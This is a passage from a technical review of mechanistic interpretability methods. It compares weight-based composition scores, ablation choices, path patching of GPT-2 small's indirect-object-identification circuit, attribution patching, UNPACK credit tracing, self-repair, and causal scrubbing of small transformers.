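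They then tested how well each measure picks out the 36 heads in GPT-2 small with a known role in the IOI task or a closely related one. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking should get about 0.25, the Projection Kernel scored 0.446 for query-side connections and 0.451 for key-side connections. The composition score got 0.227 and 0.352. The test favours measures that suit one well-studied circuit, since a high-scoring pair without a label may do something real on another task. The Projection Kernel also gives low values to some connections in the known IOI circuit.

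Across all pairs, the two measures largely agree, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that fall is due to the selection, because choosing pairs that are high on either measure weakens the correlation. Still, a researcher looking for a head's main inputs would look at the top-ranked pairs, which the two measures order quite differently.

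### What the scores leave out

The scores treat all directions in the stream as equally likely, but in real text some are more common than others. Suppose an earlier head's matrix is diag(10, 1) and a later head's is diag(1, 0). The score is 0.995, close to the maximum. But if the first coordinate is always zero in the vectors the earlier head attends to, nothing passes from that head to the later one.

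A low score can also be misleading. If the earlier head's matrix is diag(0, 1) and the later head's is diag(10, 1), the score is 0.10. But if no component writes to the first coordinate at the positions the later head reads, the earlier head could still supply all of the later head's input. In Wang's terms, a map made from weights shows which channels the model permits, and measuring the traffic on them requires activations.

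The score can also miss a narrow channel in a large matrix. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 small each spread their weight evenly over 64 directions, and one direction matches perfectly while the others are unrelated. The match raises the score only from 0.036 to 0.039. That is nearly 8 standard deviations above chance by Yamagiwa and colleagues' formula for random subspaces, but the median for above-chance K-composition pairs in this model is 16, so the pair would not stand out. Splitting the matrices into their singular directions before comparing them can recover such channels.

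The score also depends on how the weights are written down. In the example with two identity matrices, multiplying the later one by diag(10, 1) and the earlier one by diag(0.1, 1) leaves their product unchanged, so exactly the same information passes from one head to the other, yet the score drops from 0.71 to 0.14. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the usual simplifications made to a model's weights before analysis substantially alter composition scores, even though they leave the model's predictions unchanged.

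None of the three scores includes the earlier head's attention pattern. If a previous-token head and a head that attends only to its own position had the same OV matrix, they would have the same K-composition score with an induction head, although only the previous-token head could make the induction mechanism work.

Finally, scores between heads leave out any influence that passes through the MLP layers. An MLP layer can read what a head wrote in one direction and write a transformed version in another, which a later head then reads. The product of the two heads' matrices does not include this path. For example, the key-side input that mainly determines which name L10H7, the copy-suppression head, attends to comes from the first MLP layer, so a ranking of earlier heads could not include it. Wang's map covers single MLP neurons as readers and writers, but how strongly a neuron passes on what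 it reads depends on its activation, which the weights alone don't determine.

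## Does a large contribution mean the head needs that input?

Contributions show what a head received in a particular run and weights show what it could have received, but neither shows whether the head needed an input. To test that, one has to remove the input and run the model again, and the result depends on what replaces it.

### Zero, an average, or the value from another prompt

Researchers can ablate one component's input to one head by changing only what that head reads, leaving the residual stream unchanged for everything else. They can replace the component's vector with zeros (zero ablation), its average over a set of texts (mean ablation), or its value on another prompt (resample ablation).

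In the "Aunt Sally" example, the previous-token head contributes 4 of the 8.2 points at "Sally". Suppose its contribution there averages 1.5 points over many texts and would be 3 points if the prompt had said "Uncle Sally". The rival scores stay at 4.2 and 4.8.

| Replacement | Previous-token head's contribution | Score at "Sally" | Weight on "Sally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8.2 | 95% |
| Zero | 0 | 4.2 | 26% |
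| Average over many texts | 1.5 | 5.7 | 61% |
| Value from "Uncle Sally" | 3 | 7.2 | 88% |

Zero ablation tests whether the induction head needs any of the previous-token head's output, including the part that is the same in every text. Mean ablation tests whether it needs the part that differs from the average in this text. Resampling from "Uncle Sally" tests only whether the difference between "Aunt" and "Uncle" matters, so it won't reveal the dependence if the induction head mostly responds to family titles in general.

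Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from zero ablation on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They suggest that later components may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant, which zeroing removes. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over "ABC" prompts, which have three different names. A name repeats in every IOI prompt, so an average over IOI prompts would still contain the information that there is a repeat, which the model needs for the task. They also averaged only within a sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

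### Path patching a single edge

Ablating a head's whole output shows its total effect on the model but not which later head used it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. To test whether L8H6 matters to the query of the name mover head L9H9 at the final "to", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the IOI prompt and on a matching ABC prompt, and save every head's output.
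2. Run the IOI prompt again with every head's output frozen at its saved value, except L8H6, which gets its ABC value. Record the query that L9H9 would now compute at "to".
3. Run the IOI prompt once more with nothing frozen, but give L9H9 the recorded query. Everything after L9H9 responds normally.
4. Compare the logit difference between "Alice" and "Bob" with its original value, and average the change over many prompt pairs. Wang and colleagues used more than 200.

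The same procedure tests a key or value if one records and replaces L9H9's key or value at a source position. Freezing the heads in step 2 blocks any route from L8H6 to L9H9 through another head. MLP layers are not frozen, so a route through an MLP layer still counts as direct. A path-patching result can therefore include influence that the table of component pairs would list under the MLP layer.

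The measured effect is on the model's answer, not on the head's attention. L9H9 could change where it attends without changing the answer much if later components compensate.

### Three connections in the IOI circuit

On the IOI task, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time across 100,000 prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues started from the output and repeatedly used path patching to find which heads fed the ones they had already identified, which gave them a circuit of 26 heads. Three of its connections have become a standard test for other methods, because it is known whether each one carries information into the queries, keys or values.

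**S-inhibition heads feed the name movers' queries.** Wang and colleagues wanted to find what makes the name movers attend to "Alice". They focused on the queries because the name movers' values seemed only to copy names, and "Alice" comes too early in the text for its key to hold much information about the task. They did not patch the keys to check this reasoning. Patching the queries singled out four heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "Bob" and less to "Alice". They named these S-inhibition heads because the heads suppress attention to the subject, "Bob".

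To find out what these heads write, the researchers replaced their outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Some prompts had different names in the same positions, and others had the two names swapped. The logit difference was close to

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}}+0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the information about the name is correct, unrelated or inverted. The average error was 7% of the original logit difference. So the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers mainly where the first "Bob" is, and to a lesser extent that the name to avoid is "Bob".

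**Duplicate-token and induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads' values.** The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Bob", so the position of the first "Bob" must already be stored there for them to copy it. Path patching through their queries had no significant effect, and patching through their values had the largest effect. Path patching identified four heads that are active at the second "Bob": two duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first "Bob", and two induction heads, which attend to "went", the word after it. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs with altered position information reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect.

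The duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 also affected the answer through the S-inhibition heads' keys, but in the opposite direction. A single number for how much an S-inhibition head depends on L3H0 would combine a helpful effect with a harmful one.

**Previous-token heads feed the induction heads' keys.** Wang and colleagues patched the induction heads' keys at "went" and found two main sources, L2H2 and L4H11, which both attend mostly to the previous token. The weight-based ranking in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* also put L4H11 first for every induction head. Patching the induction heads' queries at the second "Bob" revealed no significant source.

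These tests support the connections on prompts made from 15 templates. The experiments included no direct interventions on the MLP layers, though the model fails the task if every MLP layer after the first is removed.

### Gradient estimates and saturated attention

Path patching requires new runs for every connection, and larger models have far more of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a linear estimate:

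$$\text{estimated effect}=\big(n_{\text{control}}-n_{\text{original}}\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial n}.$$

Here $n$ is the quantity one would patch, such as a key, and $M$ is the outcome, such as a logit difference. Two forward runs and one backward run give an estimate for every $n$ at once.

The estimate fails when softmax is saturated. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the predicted drop in attention to "Sally" from removing the previous-token head's contribution was 19 percentage points, but the actual drop was 69. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching ranked many very important queries and keys low, often ones whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights. They instead recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and use the gradient only for the steps after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute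 than two extra forward runs.

The estimate can also fail when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass, zeroing the gradient through a different layer each time. Even then, they recommend using the estimates only to choose which components to patch properly.

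### How UNPACK passes credit backward

UNPACK, the tracing procedure of Chen and colleagues, needs one forward run and no patching or gradients. It starts from each component's direct contribution to the target logit, which is the component's credit, and passes that credit back towards the embeddings:

1. Divide a head's credit among its source positions, according to how much each position's weighted value contributes to the head's output along the relevant direction.
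2. Split each position's credit equally among the key, query and value branches.
3. In the key branch, divide the credit among the components that wrote to the source position, in proportion to their shares of the attention score. The query branch does the same for the components at the query position, and the value branch uses their shares of the value vector.
4. Treat each of those components the same way. An MLP layer has only one branch, because its values are fixed weights. Its credit goes to its neurons and then to the components that activated them.

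Suppose the induction head in the "Aunt Sally" example has 6 units of credit at "Sally", and each branch gets 2. In the key branch, the previous-token head supplied 4.0 of the 8.2 points, so it receives 0.98 units. The first MLP supplied 3.0 points and receives 0.73 units. In the query branch, the token embedding of "Aunt" receives 1.22 units.

Without its lower limit on denominators, UNPACK ranked input tokens no better than chance in a test on 15 prompts. Limits of 0.2 or more gave similar results.

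Chen and colleagues compared contributions with knockouts in five Pythia models. Using 1,000 sentences, they measured the standard deviation of each component's key-side contributions to every later head, then summed these over heads and query positions. For MLP layers, they summed the sizes of each component's contributions to the neurons' inputs. They knocked out a component by subtracting its output from the input of all later attention layers, or all later MLP layers. They then measured how much the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose on 200 other sentences.

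The table gives the rank correlation between contribution and damage, calculated within each source layer and averaged over layers. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Model | Knockouts per channel | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 116 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 116 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 156 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 156 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

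On average, then, removing components that contribute more does more damage. But each knockout cut a component off from every later attention layer at once, so the scores could be accurate in total and still be wrong for individual heads. Chen and colleagues also tested only five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores, and a high correlation is easier to get that way than among components with similar scores. The knockouts tested only the contribution scores, not the credit that UNPACK passes back from them.

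Chen and colleagues used the IOI circuit to test the credit assigned to earlier heads. On 100 prompts, they started the procedure at the receiving heads and ranked the earlier heads in each branch. The table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head of the expected type and how often any head of that type appeared.

| Connection | Median rank | Found | Median rank with first-layer heads included |
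|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name-mover queries | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition values | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition values | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Previous-token heads to induction keys | 3 | 98% | 7 |

The results also differ between branches where they should. S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 10 among inputs to the name movers' keys and appeared in only 48% of cases. However, the test used heads and roles that path patching had already identified. It shows that the expected inputs rank high, but a researcher who didn't know which inputs to expect would also have to deal with the other high-ranking ones.

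In the query branch of the induction heads, duplicate-token heads had a median rank of 1 and appeared in every case, even with first-layer heads excluded. But Wang and colleagues found no significant effect from patching any head into those queries. Credit in the query branch depends on the score at one source position, so a component could get credit for raising the scores at every source position equally, even though this would not change the attention pattern. It is unclear whether that happens here, but a high rank in the query branch did not indicate a measurable effect on the answer.

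### Credit that remains when the task is gone

The last column of the table above is worse because first-layer heads take many of the top places. Chen and colleagues suspected that these heads contribute to every prompt, whether or not it contains an IOI task. A single prompt can't show this, so they paired each IOI prompt with an ABC prompt that has the same structure but no repeated name, and compared the heads' credit on the two.

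The heads in the three connections appeared among the inputs much less often on the ABC prompts. In layers 2 to 6 (counting the first layer as 0), their appearances fell by 30 to 70 percentage points. The strongest heads outside the known connections lost at most 19 points, and first-layer heads hardly changed. For inputs to the S-inhibition heads, the individual figures included:

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Share of credit, IOI | Share of credit, ABC |
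|---|---|---|---|
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| L5H5 | Induction | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| L0H11 | None | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token | 10.8% | 14.7% |

On the IOI prompts alone, L0H11 looks three times as important as L3H0. The matched control shows that, of the two, only L3H0's credit depends on the repeated name. Chen and colleagues conclude that first-layer components act like a bias, a constant present in every prompt. UNPACK's arithmetic may be part of the reason these components receive credit. In the worked example, the first MLP received 0.73 units through the keys, although it added the same 3 points at every source position and so did not affect where the induction head attended.

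But stable credit doesn't prove that a head is irrelevant to the task. Path patching identified L0H1 as a duplicate-token head, yet its share of the credit rose when the repeated name was gone. A head can write about the same amount on both prompts but write different information, such as that a name has appeared before on one and that it is new on the other. Comparing credit would miss that difference, but patching in the head's ABC output would test for it.

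An input that acts like a bias may still be necessary for a later head to work properly, just as an MLP neuron may need its bias to stay inactive on most inputs. A matched control only shows that the input doesn't explain why the head behaves differently on this task.

Some tasks have no suitable control. Chen and colleagues also tried UNPACK on the prompts that ask for a year later than one in the text. When they excluded first-layer heads, the first MLP and the embeddings, every known group of inputs had a member in the top four. With everything included, most groups' best members ranked near tenth. They had no matched prompt without the task, so they couldn't check whether the higher-ranked components were acting like a bias. Ranks also varied widely within groups. After the exclusions, the six heads that should feed one MLP layer ranked from 2nd to 31st.

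### Circuit Fingerprints and shares of a task signal

Splitting only the difference between two prompts is one way to keep constants out from the start. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) does this with pairs such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". A component that writes the same vector for both prompts has a difference of zero, so it gets no share.

They also need to know which part of the difference matters. Their hypothesis is that answer tokens reveal this, so they run "Paris" and "Rome" through the model on their own and use the difference between the resulting vectors as the task's direction. At a later head, let $d_K$ be the direction in the residual stream that carries the task signal to its keys. The share of the key signal that comes from component $b$ is

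$$R_b^{(K)}=\frac{\Delta c_b^{\top}\,d_K}{\Delta x^{\top}\,d_K},$$

where $\Delta c_b$ is the difference in the component's output between the two prompts and $\Delta x$ is the difference in the whole stream. The shares over all earlier components add up to 1, and queries and values have shares of their own. If two components supply 3 and 1 units along $d_K$, their shares are 75% and 25%.

Saurez and colleagues combine the three sets of shares by weighting each branch according to how much it matters, rather than equally. They compute the head's output for all eight combinations of queries, keys and values from the two prompts. A branch's weight is the average effect of switching it from one prompt to the other, which is called the Shapley value in game theory. Unlike the shares, the weights require a small intervention inside the head.

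The Circuit Fingerprints paper compared its circuits with those from edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to score connections, and EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the two prompts to reduce the saturation problem. The test keeps a circuit's highest-scoring connections, patches the others, and measures how closely the result matches the full model, where 0 is best. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Circuit Fingerprints scored 0.06 and both gradient methods scored 0.03. Across eleven combinations of model and task, Circuit Fingerprints did worse than EAP-IG every time. It beat EAP once, tied three times and did worse seven times, though many of the gaps were only a few hundredths.

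That is a respectable result for a method without gradients, but it doesn't validate the individual shares, because the test scores whole circuits and a circuit can perform well even if the shares of one head's inputs are wrong. The procedure also covers only the final token position, so it can't test two of the three IOI connections, which pass information at the second "Bob" and at "went".

The branch weights also conflict with the earlier patching results. Saurez and colleagues found that keys mattered most for S-inhibition heads, while Wang and colleagues found that values did. The two studies may disagree because they measured different outcomes. The Shapley weights are based on how far a head's own output points towards the answer. But S-inhibition heads work by changing the name movers' queries, and a signal that changes those queries need not point towards either name.

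Saurez and colleagues intervened more directly by steering the model with the directions. On 100 IOI prompts, steering at full strength lowered the probability of the right name to 0.014 and the logit difference to −4.07. Patching in activations from the contrasting prompt lowered them to 0 and −7.34. The directions therefore affect the answer, but the results again give little evidence of how much of a head's input came from each earlier component.

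### When a head's input looks unneeded but isn't

An intervention can miss an input that the head uses if another input has the same effect. Suppose a head can attend to only two source positions. The first would score 2 points lower than the second, but two earlier components each add 6 points to its score, so it scores 10 points higher. Removing either component leaves it 4 points higher, with an attention weight of 0.98, so each component looks unnecessary. Removing both lowers the weight to 0.12.

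Testing in the other direction can help. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish noising, which puts a control value into the original run, from denoising, which puts the original value into the control run. Noising tests whether an input is necessary, and denoising tests whether restoring it is enough. In the example, restoring one component when both are missing raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.98.

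Backups can also exist later in the model. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and Wang and colleagues called eight of them backup name movers. Head L10H7, which normally lowers the score of "Alice", now slightly raised it. McDougall and colleagues' account of copy suppression explains part of this, because removing the name movers leaves less of a prediction to suppress.

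Wang and colleagues suggested that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that later layers compensate for a missing attention layer even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They ablated a head and subtracted the change in its direct contribution to the correct token's logit from the actual change in that logit. If a head contributed 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the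 head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was ablated. Because of this variation, a fixed correction, such as assuming that 70% of the effect is always hidden, would not fit the results.

Some of the repair involves no backup head at all. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and raises the logits that remain. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after the ablation, and if no other component changes,

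$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the divisor so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, which is less than half the 0.5 drop that would occur if the divisor stayed fixed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair.

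It therefore helps to measure the head's own attention or output as well as the model's answer, which is the only outcome path patching usually records. Backup heads in later layers can mask the effect of a change in an earlier head's attention on the answer, but they can't mask the change in attention itself. If two inputs to the same head are interchangeable, measuring attention isn't enough, and the inputs need to be removed in groups.

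Choosing the groups is difficult. Wang and colleagues checked their circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the logit differences. The results were similar when they removed random groups or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst cases found groups for which the logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference, because the full model had ways of doing the task that the circuit lacked.

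### When an unneeded input looks vital

An ablation can also do damage just by putting the head in a state that never occurs in normal use. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the first MLP adds 3 points to the score at every source position, so removing all of these contributions leaves the attention pattern unchanged. But setting the MLP's contribution to zero at "Sally" alone lowers the score there from 8.2 to 5.2 and the attention weight from 95% to 49%. This wrongly suggests that the head relies on the MLP to find "Sally", because the ablation created a difference between positions that wasn't there before. Replacing the contribution with its average, which is also 3, would have no effect.

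The Pythia knockouts have this weakness because they subtract a component's whole output, including any part that is the same in every text. Taking the token embedding out of the MLP layers' inputs raised perplexity by more than 1,000 in every model. Some of this damage must come from losing the tokens' identity, but some may come from giving the MLP layers inputs unlike any in training, and the knockouts don't separate the two effects.

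Zero ablation also tends to disturb layer normalisation more than mean or resample ablation does. Rushing and Nanda compared all three on one head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens to which the head contributed most. Zero ablation reduced the divisor in the final layer normalisation on every one of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. For another head, in the last layer, zeroing could raise the correct token's logit even though the head had been increasing it. Only the change in the divisor could have caused this, because no later component could respond.

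Resampling avoids impossible outputs by using the component's real output on another prompt as the replacement. (Causal scrubbing applies the same idea to a whole hypothesis about a model.) But the replacement can still conflict with the rest of the stream. If it encodes one position for the first "Bob" and the rest of the stream encodes another, the head receives a combination that no real prompt would produce. A large effect then shows that the head is sensitive to the replaced information, but the conflict may account for part of the effect's size.

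## How is importance judged in small transformers?

A claim about an attention head is easier to check in a small transformer trained on one simple task than in GPT-2 small, because nobody knows the whole algorithm that GPT-2 small uses on an IOI prompt. For a simple task, researchers can write down an algorithm, work out what each head would have to read to carry it out, and test every part of that account.

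### A transformer that checks brackets

One such model has three layers with two heads each. It classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". Its heads can attend to both earlier and later positions. The model's answer comes from the residual stream at position 0, which holds a start marker. It is right on 99.99% of random strings.

The researchers who took this model apart proposed that it works from right to left. Let $p_i$ be the share of opening brackets among all brackets from position $i$ to the end. A string balances if it passes two tests:

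- The count test requires $p_1=0.5$, which means equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.
- The horizon test requires $p_i\le 0.5$ at every position, so that every opening bracket has a closing bracket somewhere after it.

| String | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | Count test | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
|)( | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1 | pass | fail |

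Four heads do most of the work in this account. L0H0 computes $p_i$ by attending about equally to its own position and all later ones. The vectors it moves from opening brackets point almost exactly opposite to those it moves from closing brackets (their cosine is −0.995), and neither direction depends much on where the bracket stands. With $v_{\text{open}}$ and $v_{\text{close}}$ for the two vectors, its output is therefore roughly

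$$h_i\approx p_i\,v_{\text{open}}+(1-p_i)\,v_{\text{close}}\approx(2p_i-1)\,v_{\text{open}} .$$

When the query is an opening bracket, L0H0's scores hardly depend on the kind of bracket at the source, so position almost entirely determines the attention pattern.

The first two MLP layers then turn $p_i$ into pass-or-fail results. L1H0 and L2H0 copy the count test result from position 1 to position 0. L2H1 reads the horizon test result at every position, attends mostly to positions that fail, and writes the outcome to position 0.

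### Causal scrubbing

Path patching tests one connection at a time, while causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis about how the model works by making, at once, every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. If an input is unimportant under the hypothesis, its value is taken from a random string. If it matters only because it carries some feature, the random string must agree with the original on that feature. To allow these replacements, the researchers rewrite the model as a tree in which every path has its own copy of the input.

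Suppose the claim is that L1H0 and L2H0 carry the count test, that L2H1 carries the horizon test, and that nothing else feeds the answer directly. For the original string "(())", the replacements could be these:

| Part of the model | Replacement string | What it must share with "(())" |
|---|---|---|
| L1H0 |)( | Result of the count test |
| L2H0 | )(() | Result of the count test |
| L2H1 |)) | Result of the horizon test |
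| All other direct inputs to the answer | ))() | Nothing |

None of the four strings balances. If the claim is right, the scrubbed model should still answer "balanced".

The researchers repeat this for 2,000 strings and compute the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. They then place it on a scale between the original model and a baseline that knows nothing about the string:

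$$\text{loss recovered}=1-\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{model}}} .$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is 0.0003. $L_{\text{random}}$ is 4.30, the loss when the model's answers are shuffled among the strings.

| Claim | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. L1H0 and L2H0 carry the count test, L2H1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B. As A, but the count test also checks that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
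| C. As B, and L1H0 and L2H0 get this from L0H0 at position 1 and from the first bracket | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| D. As B, and L2H1 reads a separate horizon result at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| E. As D, with a corrected version of $p_i$ | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| F. The detailed accounts of all three heads together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Claim B improves on claim A by forbidding replacements like ")(()" for balanced strings. Claim A allows this replacement because the string has equal numbers of both brackets. But L2H0 writes "unbalanced" when a string begins with a closing bracket, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Forbidding such replacements halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65. Claim A scored 88% despite this flaw, because a feature that matches the real one on most strings can score well.

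Claim C concerns what L1H0 and L2H0 read. As a control, the researchers kept claim C but gave L0H0 a random string on its way to these two heads, which recovered 84%. The evidence that L0H0 matters to these heads is therefore the gap between 84% and 88%. Most of the 88% would have been recovered anyway, because L2H1 still received a suitable string and the first bracket was still right. The researchers also replaced everything in L0H0's output except the part predicted from $p_1$ along a single direction. The loss barely changed (0.53), which supports the formula above.

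Claim D is a stricter test because it draws up to 40 inputs to L2H1 independently, and a sign of failure in any of them can flip the answer. If each draw had a 2% chance of containing such a sign, 40 draws would include at least one 55% of the time. Part of the damage came from an oversimplified description of L0H0, which also gives some attention to earlier brackets. Claim E accounts for this attention by using a weighted average of the shares before and after each position.

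When the researchers made claim D more specific by saying which components supply L2H1's input at each position, the loss recovered rose from 77% to 84%. This was unexpected, because a more specific claim permits more replacements and so should not recover more of the loss. The increase probably occurred because the terms now came from different strings, and mixing them hid stray signs of failure. The researchers don't count it as support for the claim. They suggest letting an adversary choose among the permitted replacements, including ones that draw all the terms from the same string.

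The account is also incomplete. L2H0's output pushes towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that pass the count test but fail the horizon test, which it would not do if the head carried only the count test. Some early evidence suggests that L1H1, which the account leaves out, detects horizon failures and passes this information to L2H0 through position 1.

### Losing to a constant guess

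Only 26% of the test strings balance. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

$$-0.26\ln 0.26-0.74\ln 0.74\approx 0.57 .$$

The most detailed account has a loss of 1.22, which is much worse than that. One of the researchers pointed this out in a comment after publication and conceded that the original table should have included the comparison.

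The problem affects more than the last row. The constant guess would score 87% on the loss-recovered scale. Claims A and C barely beat that, claims D and E fall short of it, and only claim B is clearly better. Scores on this scale are so high because the shuffled answers that set its zero point are so bad. They are wrong 39% of the time, and the model is so confident that each mistake adds about 11 units of loss.

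The researchers replied that the 72% account is still meaningful. The scrubbed model is very confident, so each error adds a lot to its loss, and they expect that rescaling its output would make it much better than the constant. They didn't report trying this. The scrubbed model's 82% accuracy gives their reply some support, since always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. Another commenter didn't object to such tests but thought others shouldn't be expected to care about a worse-than-constant number without a very thorough justification.

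It seems safest to use these percentages only to compare scrubs of the same model. The increase from 88% to 93% is good evidence that the first bracket matters. The 72% figure is a poor guide to how much of the model anyone has explained.

### Scrubbing an induction head's queries, keys and values

The same group applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. Two of its second-layer heads behave as induction heads. The group tested only contexts ending in a kind of token for which induction tends to help. Replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The group used this gap of 0.053 as the scale for its scores, with 0% meaning that the heads don't help, so a constant guess can't inflate the score.

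The researchers started with the textbook inputs (token embeddings for the query and value, the previous-token head for the key) and scrubbed everything else, first for the query, key and value separately and then for all three together. They then permitted more inputs step by step.

| Inputs left intact | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook inputs only | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
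| All first-layer heads, for what they carry from the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with three heads treated as attending only to the current token for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

In the second and third rows, the first-layer heads used attention patterns from another text, so only the content they moved could help.

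The textbook version does worst on the query. Several first-layer heads attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it, which adds a transformed version of that token to the residual stream. The induction heads' queries evidently depend on this transformed version as well as on the original embedding. The three heads in the last row attend to earlier copies, but a copy has the same embedding as the current token, so treating these heads as attending only to the current token changes little.

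Wang and colleagues found no comparable source for these queries when they used patching on GPT-2 small. The two models may differ, or patching one head at a time may have missed inputs that scrubbing removes together.

The third row suggests that these heads match more than one token. Including the token two positions back helped both queries and keys, which is consistent with a head attending more strongly when the last two tokens both match an earlier passage.

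### IOI with two heads

Researchers can also train a model from scratch on only the task of interest. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduced IOI to three names followed by a marker. After "John Mary Mary" the answer is "John", and after "John Mary John" it is "Mary". With six names there are only 60 possible sequences, so every training batch contained all of them.

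The models have no MLP layers or normalisation, and their residual stream has eight dimensions. A model with one layer and one head gives each of the two names a probability of about a half. Replacing that head with two heads of half the size keeps the number of parameters the same, and the model is then always right.

To measure each head's contribution, Adhikari projected the heads' outputs at the final marker onto the directions of the two names. The first head's output lies mainly along the sum of the two directions, and the second's lies mainly along the right name's direction minus the wrong name's. For example, if the first head adds 2 points to each name, and the second adds 2 to the right name and subtracts 2 from the wrong one, the right name totals 4 and the wrong name 0. The real split is less clean, because the second head's output also lies partly along the sum.

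Adhikari then gave all six names the same averaged embedding, so that a head could distinguish them only by position. The first head's attention looked the same as before, on the first two names, so it depends on position. The second head attended mainly to the third name. With the real embeddings, its average attention also changed with the order of the names, shifting towards the third name and the one that isn't repeated. Adhikari concludes that the second head combines position with context.

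The query at the final marker is the same vector in all 60 sequences, because the token and position there never change and no earlier layer has written anything. The first two names therefore get the same scores in "John Mary Mary" as in "John Mary John", and the ratio of attention between them is also the same. The third name can only change how much attention is left for the other names, so the second head can't find the repeated name by comparing names. A simpler scheme would also solve the task if one head added the first two names and the other subtracted the third, leaving the answer. The trained second head doesn't follow this scheme exactly, but its preference for the third position is consistent with it.

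Adhikari also trained a model of the same shape without positional embeddings. It reached about 70% accuracy, with both heads attending mostly to the right name, so the task doesn't strictly require positions. But this is little evidence about the original heads, because the retrained model found a different solution. Ablation tests whether a given head needs an input, which retraining doesn't do because it only shows whether some other set of weights could work without that input.

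A further model has two layers with one head each. Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from what the second head reads, on one side at a time:

| Side that loses the first layer's output | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query | about 100% |
| Value | 93% |
| Key | 27% |

The paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to interactions between queries and keys, but these figures point to queries and values, as does the paper's discussion of them. The first drop is oddly large. A model missing only the information about which name was repeated could still pick one of the two names at random and be right half the time. The fall to about zero suggests that the subtraction steered the head towards wrong answers, which is a known risk of removing an input outright.

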